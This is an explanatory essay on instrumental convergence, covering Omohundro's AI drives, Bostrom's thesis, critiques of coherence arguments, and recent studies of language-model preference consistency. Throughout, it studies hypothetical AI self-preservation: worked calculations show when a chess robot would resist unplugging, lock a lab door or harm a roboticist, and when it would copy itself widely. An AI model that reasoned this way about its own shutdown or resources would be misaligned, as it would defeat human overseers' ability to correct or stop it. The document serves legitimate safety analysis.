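# Self-protection and resource acquisition in rational AI agents, and the formal certification of limited systems

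## The claim, its origin and the terms it uses

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that goal-seeking systems, including artificial intelligence (AI) systems, will pursue many of the same means even when their aims are very different, because a few things, such as staying in operation and having money, energy and computers, help with almost any aim. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version in 2007 and 2008. He argued that an autonomous system with a harmless goal can still have reasons to stop people from switching it off and to gather resources at their expense. For example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't win once it is unplugged.

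Omohundro later added a remedy to the warning. He proposed that engineers can prove mathematically that a deliberately restricted system will stay within stated limits, and can then use such systems to help design and check less restricted ones. His journal article *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014) contains both the warning and the remedy.

### The vocabulary

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on the results it expects from them. A satellite navigator that compares the likely driving times on two roads and picks the quicker one is a simple agent, but a kettle that switches off when the water boils isn't. The definition doesn't depend on how the system works internally. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro said he did not care whether a system ran on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms,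 since all of them would face the same pressures.

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the case of a walker wondering whether to take an umbrella, whose utility function gives 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to getting wet. The walker does not know whether it will rain, so the utilities alone cannot settle the matter. What settles it is expected utility, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

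$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. Suppose the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore takes the umbrella.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the walker's utilities were 8, 4 and 2, the ranking would be the same, but getting wet would be only a little worse than carrying an umbrella. Leaving the umbrella at home would then have an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for carrying it, so the walker should leave it. Similarly, if we know only that a machine ranks staying on above being shut down, we cannot predict whether it will resist shutdown when resisting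 has serious drawbacks or is likely to fail.

The argument does not require agents to be selfish. A utility function can rank world peace highest, and Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) applies the argument to both peace-seeking and money-seeking agents.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. If a woman buys a train ticket to visit her sister, the visit is her final goal and getting the ticket is an instrumental one. Omohundro uses "drive" to mean an instrumental tendency that an agent will act on unless something counteracts it. For example, a company that exists to make a profit has a drive to enlarge its cash reserves, though a rule in its charter may override that drive. Omohundro claimed only that ignoring a drive makes an agent's final goal harder to achieve,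 so the agent will not ignore it without a reason.

The remedy uses two terms from software engineering. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, such as "the lift doors never open while the car is moving". Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies its specification. For the lift, an engineer would describe the controller and motor mathematically and prove that no sequence of button presses leads to open doors and a moving car. The proof covers only what is in the model, so if the model leaves out a worn door latch, the proof doesn't rule out a failure caused by that latch.

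### From 2007 to 2014

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, presented at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007, Omohundro began with a machine that understands its own workings and can change them. He argued that its behaviour would be predictable, even though each version could differ from the last. It would look for ways in which it wastes resources by its own standards and repair them, until it behaved like the rational agent of economics textbooks. From this he derived four drives, towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He saw creativity as the hopeful one and thought that music, love and poetry might come out of it. The abstract of the 2014 article no longer lists creativity, but it lists replication separately, where the 2007 paper had treated it only as a tactic of self-preservation.

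A second paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), appeared online that November and in a conference volume the following February. In it, Omohundro kept the word "drive" from the first paper and argued against the idea that an AI system with harmless goals will be harmless.

In these first papers Omohundro looked for safety mainly in a careful choice of goals and in the social setting around the machines. He had added proof to the plan by July 2011, when his company, Self-Aware Systems, posted the abstract of a talk at Monash University in Australia. The abstract includes mathematical guarantees for intentionally limited systems and proposes working in stages because people will probably need the help of AI systems to make AI systems safe in general. A magazine article he posted in January 2012 uses the scaffolding image but puts the limits into the system's own values. By the 2014 article he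 wanted both a proof from outside the system and a system with no motive to break what the proof guarantees.

Meanwhile the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had restated the first half of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and named it the instrumental convergence thesis, the name still used. He argued that an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it first secures certain instrumental values, and that this is true of many different final goals in many different circumstances. He inferred that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The five he named were survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. He also proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, one cannot assume that a very intelligent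 machine will have benevolent goals.

Bostrom credited Omohundro with the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge like those people feel. He pointed out that filing a tax return is useful for nearly every goal a modern adult might have, yet nobody would call it a drive. Their disagreement about rationality is less noticed. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to remove every inconsistency in itself that it could remove with little effort, because a rival might exploit it. Bostrom saw no strong general reason to expect this. An agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its incoherent beliefs through bets loses little by keeping some of them, and saves effort. His version of the thesis can therefore hold even if machines never come close to the economist's ideal of rationality.

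The 2014 article grew out of a keynote lecture that Omohundro gave at a conference on the risks of general AI in Oxford in December 2012. In February 2013 he posted excerpts from the preprint, including *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013) and *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013). The article appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, and the publisher made it free to read and issued a press release. Omohundro reported in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* (2014) that it was the journal's most downloaded paper by late April 2014. Most of the press articles he collected focused on the danger, and only some also covered the proposals for safe development.

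### The steps of the 2014 article

The article opens by describing the pressure to build autonomous systems. A machine that needs a person's approval can act only at a person's speed, which is too slow for high-frequency trading, last-second auction bids or missile defence. Autonomous systems are also cheap to copy, unlike businesses that need staff. Omohundro expected "very powerful autonomous systems" within a decade or so.

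Omohundro illustrates rationality with the task of designing the control system for Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence. Each interception uses two missiles at $50,000 apiece, while many of the incoming rockets cost a few hundred dollars and will land in an empty field. The designer has to weigh the expected harm from each rocket against the expected cost of stopping it, which is an expected-utility calculation. Where lives are at stake, he argues, designers will want this calculation done as well as possible, so they will build machines that come close to maximising expected utility. The drives follow from this, since a rational system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself, copy itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

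A drive can do harm only if there are weaknesses to exploit, and Omohundro next argues that there are. He lists disasters that nobody intended. In 1996 an Ariane 5 rocket worth $500 million exploded because its software tried to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit space. In 2003 a fault in alarm software caused a blackout in North America that affected 50 million people. He infers that a system that actively searches for weaknesses should be able to do more damage than these ordinary mistakes did. He was reasoning from past accidents to deliberate search by machines, which in 2013 was still a forecast.

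The article's main remedy is formal verification of limited systems, meaning systems confined to stated hardware, resources, actions and operating conditions. But a proof covers only the systems whose builders seek one, so Omohundro also considers harmful systems, which he sorts into seven kinds. The mildest are "sloppy" systems, whose designers meant them to be safe but made mistakes. The worst have utility functions that reward them for creating other systems and then thwarting those systems' goals. A small change to the utility function may be enough to turn a safe design into a harmful one. A system without safety limits can also use its resources more efficiently, so safe systems will need more resources than harmful ones to match them. He compares harmful systems to forest fires, which people can put out fairly easily at the start but sometimes not at all later. Someone must therefore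 watch for them, and he accepts that this may require pervasive surveillance, though he hopes that intelligent systems could limit it to precisely defined kinds of dangerous behaviour.

The last step is staged development, which he calls Safe-AI Scaffolding: provably safe limited systems help to build and verify less limited successors.

### Three questions in one argument

A reader can accept some of these steps and reject others. Much of the later dispute is hard to follow unless one distinguishes three questions.

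One question is whether such agents would have these tendencies at all. Bostrom's definition moves from a claim about usefulness (survival helps with most goals) to a claim about behaviour (many agents will pursue survival). *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects later definitions and shows that several philosophers keep only the claim about usefulness. The step from usefulness to behaviour needs an argument. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies a gap in that step, which is that most agents have several goals, and something that serves one of them may not serve the whole set. For example, a robot might value both guarding a warehouse and leaving its owners in charge. Staying switched on helps it guard the warehouse, but fighting its owners for the switch defeats the other goal, so what it will do depends on how much weight each goal carries.

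Omohundro allowed for narrower exceptions in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), where he noted that the drives do not apply to "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, and judged that these hardly matter for real systems. Vincent Müller, the philosopher who edited the 2014 special issue, raised a more basic doubt in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), where he considered it conceivable that a superintelligence would not be an agent with goals at all.

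Whether the tendencies would be dangerous is a separate question that depends largely on how strong they are. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that most people pursue money, but few rob banks for it and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. An argument that ends in catastrophe therefore needs a much stronger premise than Bostrom's thesis, namely that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue some of these values so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Evidence that a system sometimes resists shutdown is relevant to whether the tendency exists, but does not establish that premise.

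People who agree that such systems are dangerous disagree sharply about whether proof can contain them. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls proof the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) says that even if someone built a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a practical AGI would never stray far from its initial goal, and who adds that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

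Goertzel and Omohundro are partly discussing different theorems. Goertzel means a guarantee of how a general intelligence will behave in the open world, while the early proofs in Omohundro's plan cover much less, such as which machines a program runs on. Even if Goertzel is right about the broader guarantee, these narrower proofs could still be achievable.

Omohundro wrote that engineers can in principle impose limits of this kind on any system, whatever its utility function. The question about proof would then be independent of the question about drives, but he treated them as connected in practice because a system with a motive to escape its limits would look for places where the engineers' model of the machine is wrong.

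## Whether capable AI systems will act as rational agents

Omohundro's argument starts from the prediction that designers competing with one another will build systems that come close to maximising expected utility. He also expected systems that can redesign themselves to come even closer, because inconsistency would put them at a disadvantage.

### Competition and self-improvement

In *Autonomous systems are imminent* (2013), Omohundro saw speed as an advantage for both traders and armies, but argued that the pressure to take people out of decisions is strongest in war. He cited a 2010 US Air Force prediction that humans would be the weakest link in many systems by 2030, and a 2011 Defense Department goal of eventually making ground weapons fully autonomous. He also described a proposal for software agents that would run web businesses on their own, renting out storage for bitcoin and hiring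 people online for jobs they couldn't do. He expected an arms race between these businesses too.

These pressures give companies and armies a reason to want fast machines that act alone. They don't show that the machines will be rational agents in every respect. A missile-defence controller could be very good at choosing which incoming rockets to intercept and have no preferences about anything else, including its own future. Omohundro based his argument for the more general claim on self-improvement.

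In his 2008 lecture, Omohundro imagined an agent that would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. It would drive in circles, using up time and energy without becoming better off by its own standards. Rivals can profit from such an inconsistency, so markets and natural selection tend to remove it, but only where some rival is already exploiting it. A machine that can inspect its own design could also remove weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, so Omohundro expected self-improvement to bring it closer to the economist's ideal of a rational agent.

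### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can charge it 1 unit to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The agent then has A again and 3 units less money. If it began with 300 units and its preferences never change, it has no money left after 100 rounds. Philosophers call this a money pump.

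The exact result behind the example appears in a critic's reply to *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), an essay by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Let $w(x,y)$ be the amount an agent would pay to move from $x$ to $y$, and suppose that no series of moves that ends where it began has a positive total payment. Then if $w(x,y)>0$ and $w(y,z)>0$, it follows that $w(z,x)<0$. Otherwise the agent could go round the loop with a total payment of

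$$w(x,y)+w(y,z)+w(z,x)>0,$$

which contradicts the assumption. In the example each payment is 1 and the total is 3. An agent that nobody can pump in this way therefore has no cycles in its preferences.

The theorem assumes that the agent has a price for every possible move and that these prices don't depend on its earlier trades. It also leaves out foresight, since an agent that foresaw the whole series of offers might decline the first. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses a stricter definition in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), where a money-pump argument must describe a situation in which an otherwise rational agent pays for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing beforehand what choices it would face.

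### From avoiding cycles to maximising expected utility

Having no cycles is a long way from maximising expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences over gambles meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
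- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers coffee to tea also prefers a half chance of coffee to a half chance of tea, if it gets water otherwise in both cases.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

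Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that this theorem doesn't mention losses or exploitation. The claim that an agent must meet the four conditions or lose resources needs separate arguments, and the money pump above supports only part of one condition. For example, an agent could prefer A to B and B to C but have no preference between A and C, in which case its preferences would not be transitive even though they contain no cycle. According to Thornley, Omohundro erred in 2007 when he tried to derive the whole theorem from the avoidance of vulnerabilities, because he treated preferences without cycles as a complete ranking and left out continuity.

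Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose a woman must choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal piles of banknotes would make her prefer that pile. But many people would still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with even one does not maximise expected utility.

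One money pump targets agents with gaps in their preferences. The woman has the egg and a dollar, and swaps them for the album, which she doesn't think worse. She then swaps the album for the egg alone, which she doesn't think worse than the album, and has lost a dollar. But her preferences don't require her to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that such agents never choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, she would refuse the egg without it. He proves that agents who follow this policy are safe from every money pump of this kind. If their strict preferences are transitive, and they know what offers are coming and can reason backwards from the last one, they also never have to act against their preferences. An agent can therefore avoid sure losses without maximising expected utility.

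The critic who supplied the short theorem accepted most of this but disputed its importance. The critic pointed out that the results still hold if one assumes completeness, and that people often leave out some of a theorem's assumptions when they summarise it in English. The critic also thought that coherence alone could never establish the argument about AI risk, because one has to show separately that AI systems will have goals. The critic believed there were plausible arguments for that.

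### Whether consistency is worth its cost

The philosopher Johanna Thoma asked what an agent has done wrong when someone money-pumps it. In the example, each swap gives the agent something it prefers, so it is hard to see a mistake if we judge it by its preferences between A, B and C. The loss looks irrational because the agent also wants money. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that money-pump arguments only work if we judge agents by basic desires of this kind. But an agent that wants to keep its money can do so without permanently giving up its cyclic preferences. It could refuse one trade at the crucial moment, against its own preference, or change its preferences temporarily and then return to the cycle. Thoma concludes that the usual requirements of decision theory bind only agents that also want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations.

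An AI system need not want to be consistent for its own sake, but its makers may want it to be, because customers will not trust a machine whose choices they cannot predict. This commercial reason would not apply to every intelligent system, whereas Omohundro's argument is meant to.

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that even well-designed systems will make the effort to be fully consistent. An agent loses to a money pump only if someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the goods to trade. People who take advantage of others mostly use fraud, threats or better information, which work just as well against a perfect maximiser. Bales also points to company boards, which survive in competitive markets although majority voting can produce cycles. Suppose Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. Different majorities then prefer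 X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

Bales raises a problem for self-improvement in particular. A machine with cyclic preferences that designs a consistent successor has to leave out one of its own preferences, say for C over A. The successor will then use resources to get A instead of C, which the present machine regards as making things worse. Repairing an inconsistency can therefore mean building something that works against what the machine now wants, whereas Omohundro assumed that a machine would see its inconsistencies as faults to repair. Bales still expects some pressure towards consistency, especially in situations that come up often or where exploitation is a serious risk. Omohundro had allowed for the resources that repairs require, so the two disagree mainly about how far the process goes.

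The claim that capable AI systems will act as rational agents may also exclude almost nothing. Consider an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences seem cyclic, but one can also describe it as valuing a banana more than an apple at noon, a carrot more than a banana at one o'clock, and an apple more than a carrot at two. On that description, it gained utility from every trade. One can make any behaviour fit the claim by assigning high utility to whatever the agent does.

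The natural reply is to restrict which utility functions count. Omohundro's chess robot has the goal of winning future games, which money and computers would help it do, but a robot whose utility function gives a high number to whatever moves it happens to make has no use for either. The drives follow only if machines have goals like the chess robot's, so predicting their behaviour depends on their goals at least as much as on how rational they are. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) doubts that the threat of guaranteed losses will turn machines into expected-utility maximisers. He explicitly treats expected-utility maximisation as a substantive assumption about how agents choose, and keeps it separate from any assumption about their final goals.

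### Bounded rationality

No real machine could maximise expected utility exactly in a complicated world. Omohundro gives a formula for a system that receives a sensation $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$ at each of $N$ steps. Written as an average, the rational choice at step $t$ is

$$a_t^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(s_1,\ldots,s_N)\ \big|\ h_t,\ a,\ a_{t+1}^{*},\ldots,a_N^{*}\big],$$

where $h_t$ is everything the system has sensed and done so far. To work out the average $\mathbb{E}$, the system considers every sequence of sensations that might follow and weights the utility of each by its probability, assuming that it will also choose rationally later. With $S$ possible sensations and $A$ possible actions, a straightforward calculation takes on the order of $N S^N A^N$ steps. For 10 sensations, 10 actions and 20 steps ahead, that is about $2\times10^{41}$. A computer that performed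 a billion billion steps per second would need around six million billion years.

Bounded rationality means choosing as well as possible with limited computation. Omohundro calls systems that do this "rationally shaped". With very little computing power, the best design may be a fixed table of responses. As computing power grows, the best design adds simple learning, then memory of past events and deliberation about the future, and later the ability to reason about its own reasoning and redesign itself. He found that sufficiently powerful systems of this kind still have the drives. Weaker ones may be unable to act on them fully, but in his view they will try to gain resources and improve themselves until they can.

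This answers the objection that exact maximisation is impossible, but it makes the prediction vaguer. A system can save computation by treating many situations as the same or by planning carefully only for the cases it expects to meet. With either shortcut, some of its choices will differ from a perfect maximiser's, and we can't tell in advance from the theory whether those include decisions about being switched off. Omohundro's claim that weaker systems will keep improving themselves also assumes that they already look far enough ahead to see the benefit.

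### How consistent language models are

Omohundro wrote before large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to predict text from large collections of writing, and developers then train them further to be useful. Developers do not program a utility function over states of the world into them. Tarsney notes that the models are not very agentic alone, but that engineers can build agents around them. A user states an objective, the model makes a plan, and other software carries out the plan and reports the results back.

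*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that such models nevertheless have something like a utility function. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They looked for one set of utilities that would reproduce the answers, allowing for some randomness. The fit improved as models became more capable, and in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. The larger models also valued a gamble at close to the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

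Mazeika and colleagues also looked for instrumental value in models. They described 20 simple processes in which a starting situation leads to a good or a bad end with stated probabilities. Larger models came closer to rating the starting situations solely by where they led. The pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, so the ratings seem to have depended on what the models had learned about cause and effect.

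Their results on the distant future fit the rational ideal less well. The team offered models $1,000 now or various sums up to five years later, and found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to. For example, an agent might divide the value of a payment by one plus the number of months it must wait. It would then prefer $1,000 now to $1,500 next month, which is worth only $750 to it. If both payments are a year further off, they are worth about $77 and $107, so it prefers the $1,500. Once the year has passed, it will switch to the $1,000, so it cannot rely on its later self to carry out its plans. Mazeika and colleagues found that the hyperbolic curve fitted better as models grew, so on this measure larger models were further from having stable long-run preferences.

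Later studies have challenged the claim that the models' preferences are coherent. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from the same collection and wrote six variants of each, making the relevant good or bad feature stronger or weaker in steps. If a model chooses a statement over some alternative, it should choose an improved version at least as often. They compared all seven versions of 100 statements with 30 alternatives each, and counted the statement-alternative pairs for which the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed this test for 41.3 per cent of pairs without reasoning and 58.6 per cent when it could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better, at 54.1 and 74.3 per cent.

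This test is strict, because one small dip fails a whole curve. Seven different numbers in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries, so the models are far from random. The preferential gaps Thornley describes cannot explain the failures, because a gap would leave the curve flat, which passes, whereas these models sometimes chose a better version less often. Reasoning helped at every model size, but size alone did not help, which counts against a simple forecast that more capable models will be more coherent.

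Averaging may also have made the models look more orderly than they are. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using 12 sets of questions per model. The choices leaned towards a single ranking in 60 per cent of the sets, but the model followed that ranking at least nine times in ten on every pair in only 13 per cent. When each model's answers were averaged across the sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear moral ranking, though for three of them it matched none of the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues had likewise pooled answers over different orders of presentation. Wasson and colleagues tested the models with reasoning switched off, so their figures may understate how consistently the same models choose when they reason first.

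Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, offer an explanation similar to the company board example. They asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms, and found cycles that random error around one ranking could not produce, even with the wording and order of the questions fixed. In many cases, though not all, a mixture of several consistent rankings predicted the answers better. They suggest that a model contains something like a parliament of viewpoints learned from millions of writers. This explanation is incomplete, because some models also needed several rankings for city populations, where there is a right answer and no clash of values.

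How consistently models choose varies with the subject of the choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that when models chose between investment portfolios, between 95.7 and 100 per cent of the triples tested were free of cycles. But the models broke another standard condition, that adding a third option should not change how an agent weighs the first two. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgments of what users would want in flights, apartments and hotels, and no single utility function fitted the answers. Those judgments were about other people's preferences, so they bear more on how well an assistant represents its user than on what the assistant itself would pursue.

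Most of these tests also forced the models to pick one option. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the same practice in the data that developers collect from people to train AI systems. Forced choices don't let people answer that two things are not comparable, and can make a rational person look inconsistent. For the same reason, a model's growing decisiveness in such tests is weak evidence that its preferences are complete.

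Even a consistent ranking of outcomes may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices and predicted new choices correctly 94 per cent of the time. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The models were capable of better work, since what they wrote when simply told to try hard won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. Their work also got worse when the promised outcome was harmful, so they were not simply ignoring the sponsor.

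The result may matter less than it seems for an agent built on such a model. The agent's goal usually comes from a user's instruction, and instructions did change how well the models worked. A person who tells the agent to win a chess tournament gives it an objective for the length of the task, whether or not the model ranks parrots and paintings consistently. Staying switched on helps the agent achieve that objective even if its other preferences have many gaps. Similarly, the woman who cannot choose between the egg and the album still has a reason to stop a thief from taking both.

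## How self-protection, replication and resource acquisition follow from a goal

To show where the drives come from, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a hypothetical chess robot whose utility function counts only its victories over strong opponents. The function has no terms for plugs, money, computers or people. The robot knows enough about the world to predict the results of its actions, and it picks the action with the highest expected number of wins.

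Each drive comes from combining this goal with a fact about the world. In his 2016 post, Omohundro expressed several of them as single if-then sentences. For example, if your goal is to play good chess, and you can play more of it by making copies of yourself, then you should try to make copies. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this logic, while adults at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, and shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence. The logic is simple, but each conclusion depends on a condition that holds for some goals and situations and not for others.

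Saying that the robot "wants" to stay switched on means only that it ranks futures in which it stays on above similar futures in which it doesn't, and chooses accordingly. Some critics have objected that words such as "want" and "try" suggest feelings, as *Instrumental succession* (2026) notes, but the argument doesn't require the robot to have any.

### Self-protection

A robot whose utility function counts only wins has a reason to prevent people from unplugging it, because it can't win while unplugged. Omohundro argues that if it expects a roboticist to keep trying, it also has a reason to kill the roboticist, since its utility function gives murder no negative weight. Damage and theft could also keep it from winning, so it would benefit from a tougher body, backups of its data in several places, protection against hackers, and the ability to tell when people are deceiving it.

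This follows only if the goal requires the robot to keep running. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a matter of logic, since shutting an agent down before it has had the time it needs to achieve a goal reduces how fully it achieves that goal. A goal the robot has already achieved gives it no reason to prevent a shutdown. The robot must also know that it is a machine with a plug and be able to affect what happens to the plug. A chess program that considers only positions on the board meets neither condition, however well it plays.

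An agent also has reason to resist only if it expects to gain more than it loses by doing so. In his September 2007 talk, Omohundro said that most agents will give the lowest possible utility to outcomes in which they die, and so will do almost anything to avoid them. But giving an outcome the lowest possible utility doesn't imply that an agent will do almost anything to avoid it, as a small calculation shows.

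Suppose that running on is worth $V = 1{,}000$ wins to the robot, and that there is a chance $p = 0.3$ that someone will unplug it before it plays any of those games. If it leaves the plug alone, it can expect

$$(1-p)V = 0.7 \times 1{,}000 = 700$$

wins. Suppose it can instead make sure that nobody unplugs it, at a cost of $c$ wins, because guarding the plug takes time away from chess. It can then expect $1{,}000 - c$. Resisting is better only if

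$$V - c > (1-p)V, \quad\text{that is,}\quad c < pV = 300.$$

If fitting a lock to the socket means giving up 20 wins, the robot expects 980 wins with the lock and 700 without it, so it fits the lock. If it can protect itself only by moving to a remote site with few good opponents, which means giving up 400 wins, it expects 600 wins there and 700 if it stays, so it stays and leaves the plug unprotected. Being unplugged is the worst possible outcome in both cases, with a score of zero. The robot's choice depends on how much an action reduces the chance of being unplugged and how many wins the robot gives up by taking it.

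Resistance can also fail. Suppose it works with probability $s$, and the owners scrap any robot that tries and fails. Resisting then gives $sV - c$, which is more than 700 only if $s$ is above 0.7, even if $c$ is zero. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) makes a similar point about AI systems that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. A lower chance of success also weakens their motive for conflict, so their choice depends on what they could expect from cooperating. If the robot's owners come to trust machines that leave their plugs alone, and unplug only one in ten, cooperation is worth 900 wins. The robot would then accept a loss of at most 100 wins in exchange for certain protection.

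A designer can discourage resistance by making the utility function penalize harm. Suppose that fighting off the roboticist takes time worth 20 wins and has a one-in-ten chance of injuring someone, and that the function now subtracts 5,000 wins for an injury. The expected penalty is 500 wins, which brings the expected loss from fighting to 520, so the robot doesn't fight. But the penalty covers only what the designer thought of. If the robot can lock the laboratory door at a loss of 50 wins without hurting anyone, it will do that instead.

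Omohundro describes the same difficulty with theft in *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012). If a designer gives the robot a strong aversion to coming within ten feet of a cash machine, it might rob people from ten feet away. If the designer then forbids it to take things by force, it might hire someone else to take them.

A robot gains less from continuing to run if it can complete its goal quickly. Suppose it wants only to win one chess game, it is a few moves from checkmate, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone will unplug it first. Then $pV$ is a thousandth of a win, and after checkmate it is zero. The robot would not take a precaution that seriously distracted it from the game. But it has no later games to save time or electricity for, so it would still take any precaution that didn't interfere with this one. A short task therefore makes resistance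 nearly worthless to the robot, but the robot refrains only if resisting would set back its goal at least slightly.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many aims, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take and the attempt might well fail. Gallow points out that "will be incentivised" can mean either, which hides the gap in Bostrom's thesis between what is useful to an agent and what the agent will do. Safety from unplugging is useful to the chess robot no matter how many wins it must give up to get it, but is worth pursuing only if it must give up fewer than 300.

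Gallow also imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It doesn't need to improve its own mind, invent technology or hoard resources, and stopping to do any of these would delay the delivery.

The agent still has some reason to protect itself during the errand. Suppose that failing to deliver would be as bad as a 1,000-minute delay, and that the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being switched off on the way. It would spend at most 0.1 minutes, or six seconds, on preventing that. But if crossing against the lights meant a 1 per cent risk of being destroyed by a car, avoiding the risk would be worth up to ten minutes, so the agent would wait for the green light. A standing order to keep the fridge stocked for ten years would justify many precautions that take too long for a single errand.

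Some people have answered Gallow that a superintelligent system could acquire money, technology and better thinking at so little cost that it would pursue them anyway. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires, which could be anything if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true.

That is a good reply when the agent dislikes the act itself. A robot that hates leaving the chessboard may hate it just as much after it becomes more capable. But other precautions are unattractive because they use time and materials that the agent could spend on its goal, and a more capable agent needs less of both. If a more capable robot can protect its plug in a tenth of the time, a precaution that would have meant 400 fewer wins now means only 40 fewer, and the robot takes it. A system that doesn't resist shutdown now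 may therefore start to resist as it becomes more capable, even if its goal stays the same.

### Copies

A robot that can copy its own program has reason to do so, because the copies may win games of their own and can carry on if something destroys the original. Damage is usually local, as with a fire in one building, so Omohundro expected systems to spread their copies over a wide area. If each of three copies has a 0.3 chance of being lost, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is $0.3^3 = 0.027$. But if the 0.3 is the chance that the owners order all three switched off together, the chance of losing all three stays at 0.3, however widely they are spread.

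The robot gains from copies in these ways only if its utility function counts what they do. In *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good*, Omohundro describes several functions a designer might write. One counts only the games that the original program wins on the original hardware. Others also count games won by improved versions of the robot or by its copies, and another values good chess played by any system anywhere. He expected self-protection to be strongest with the narrowest function, where losing the original robot means losing everything it values.

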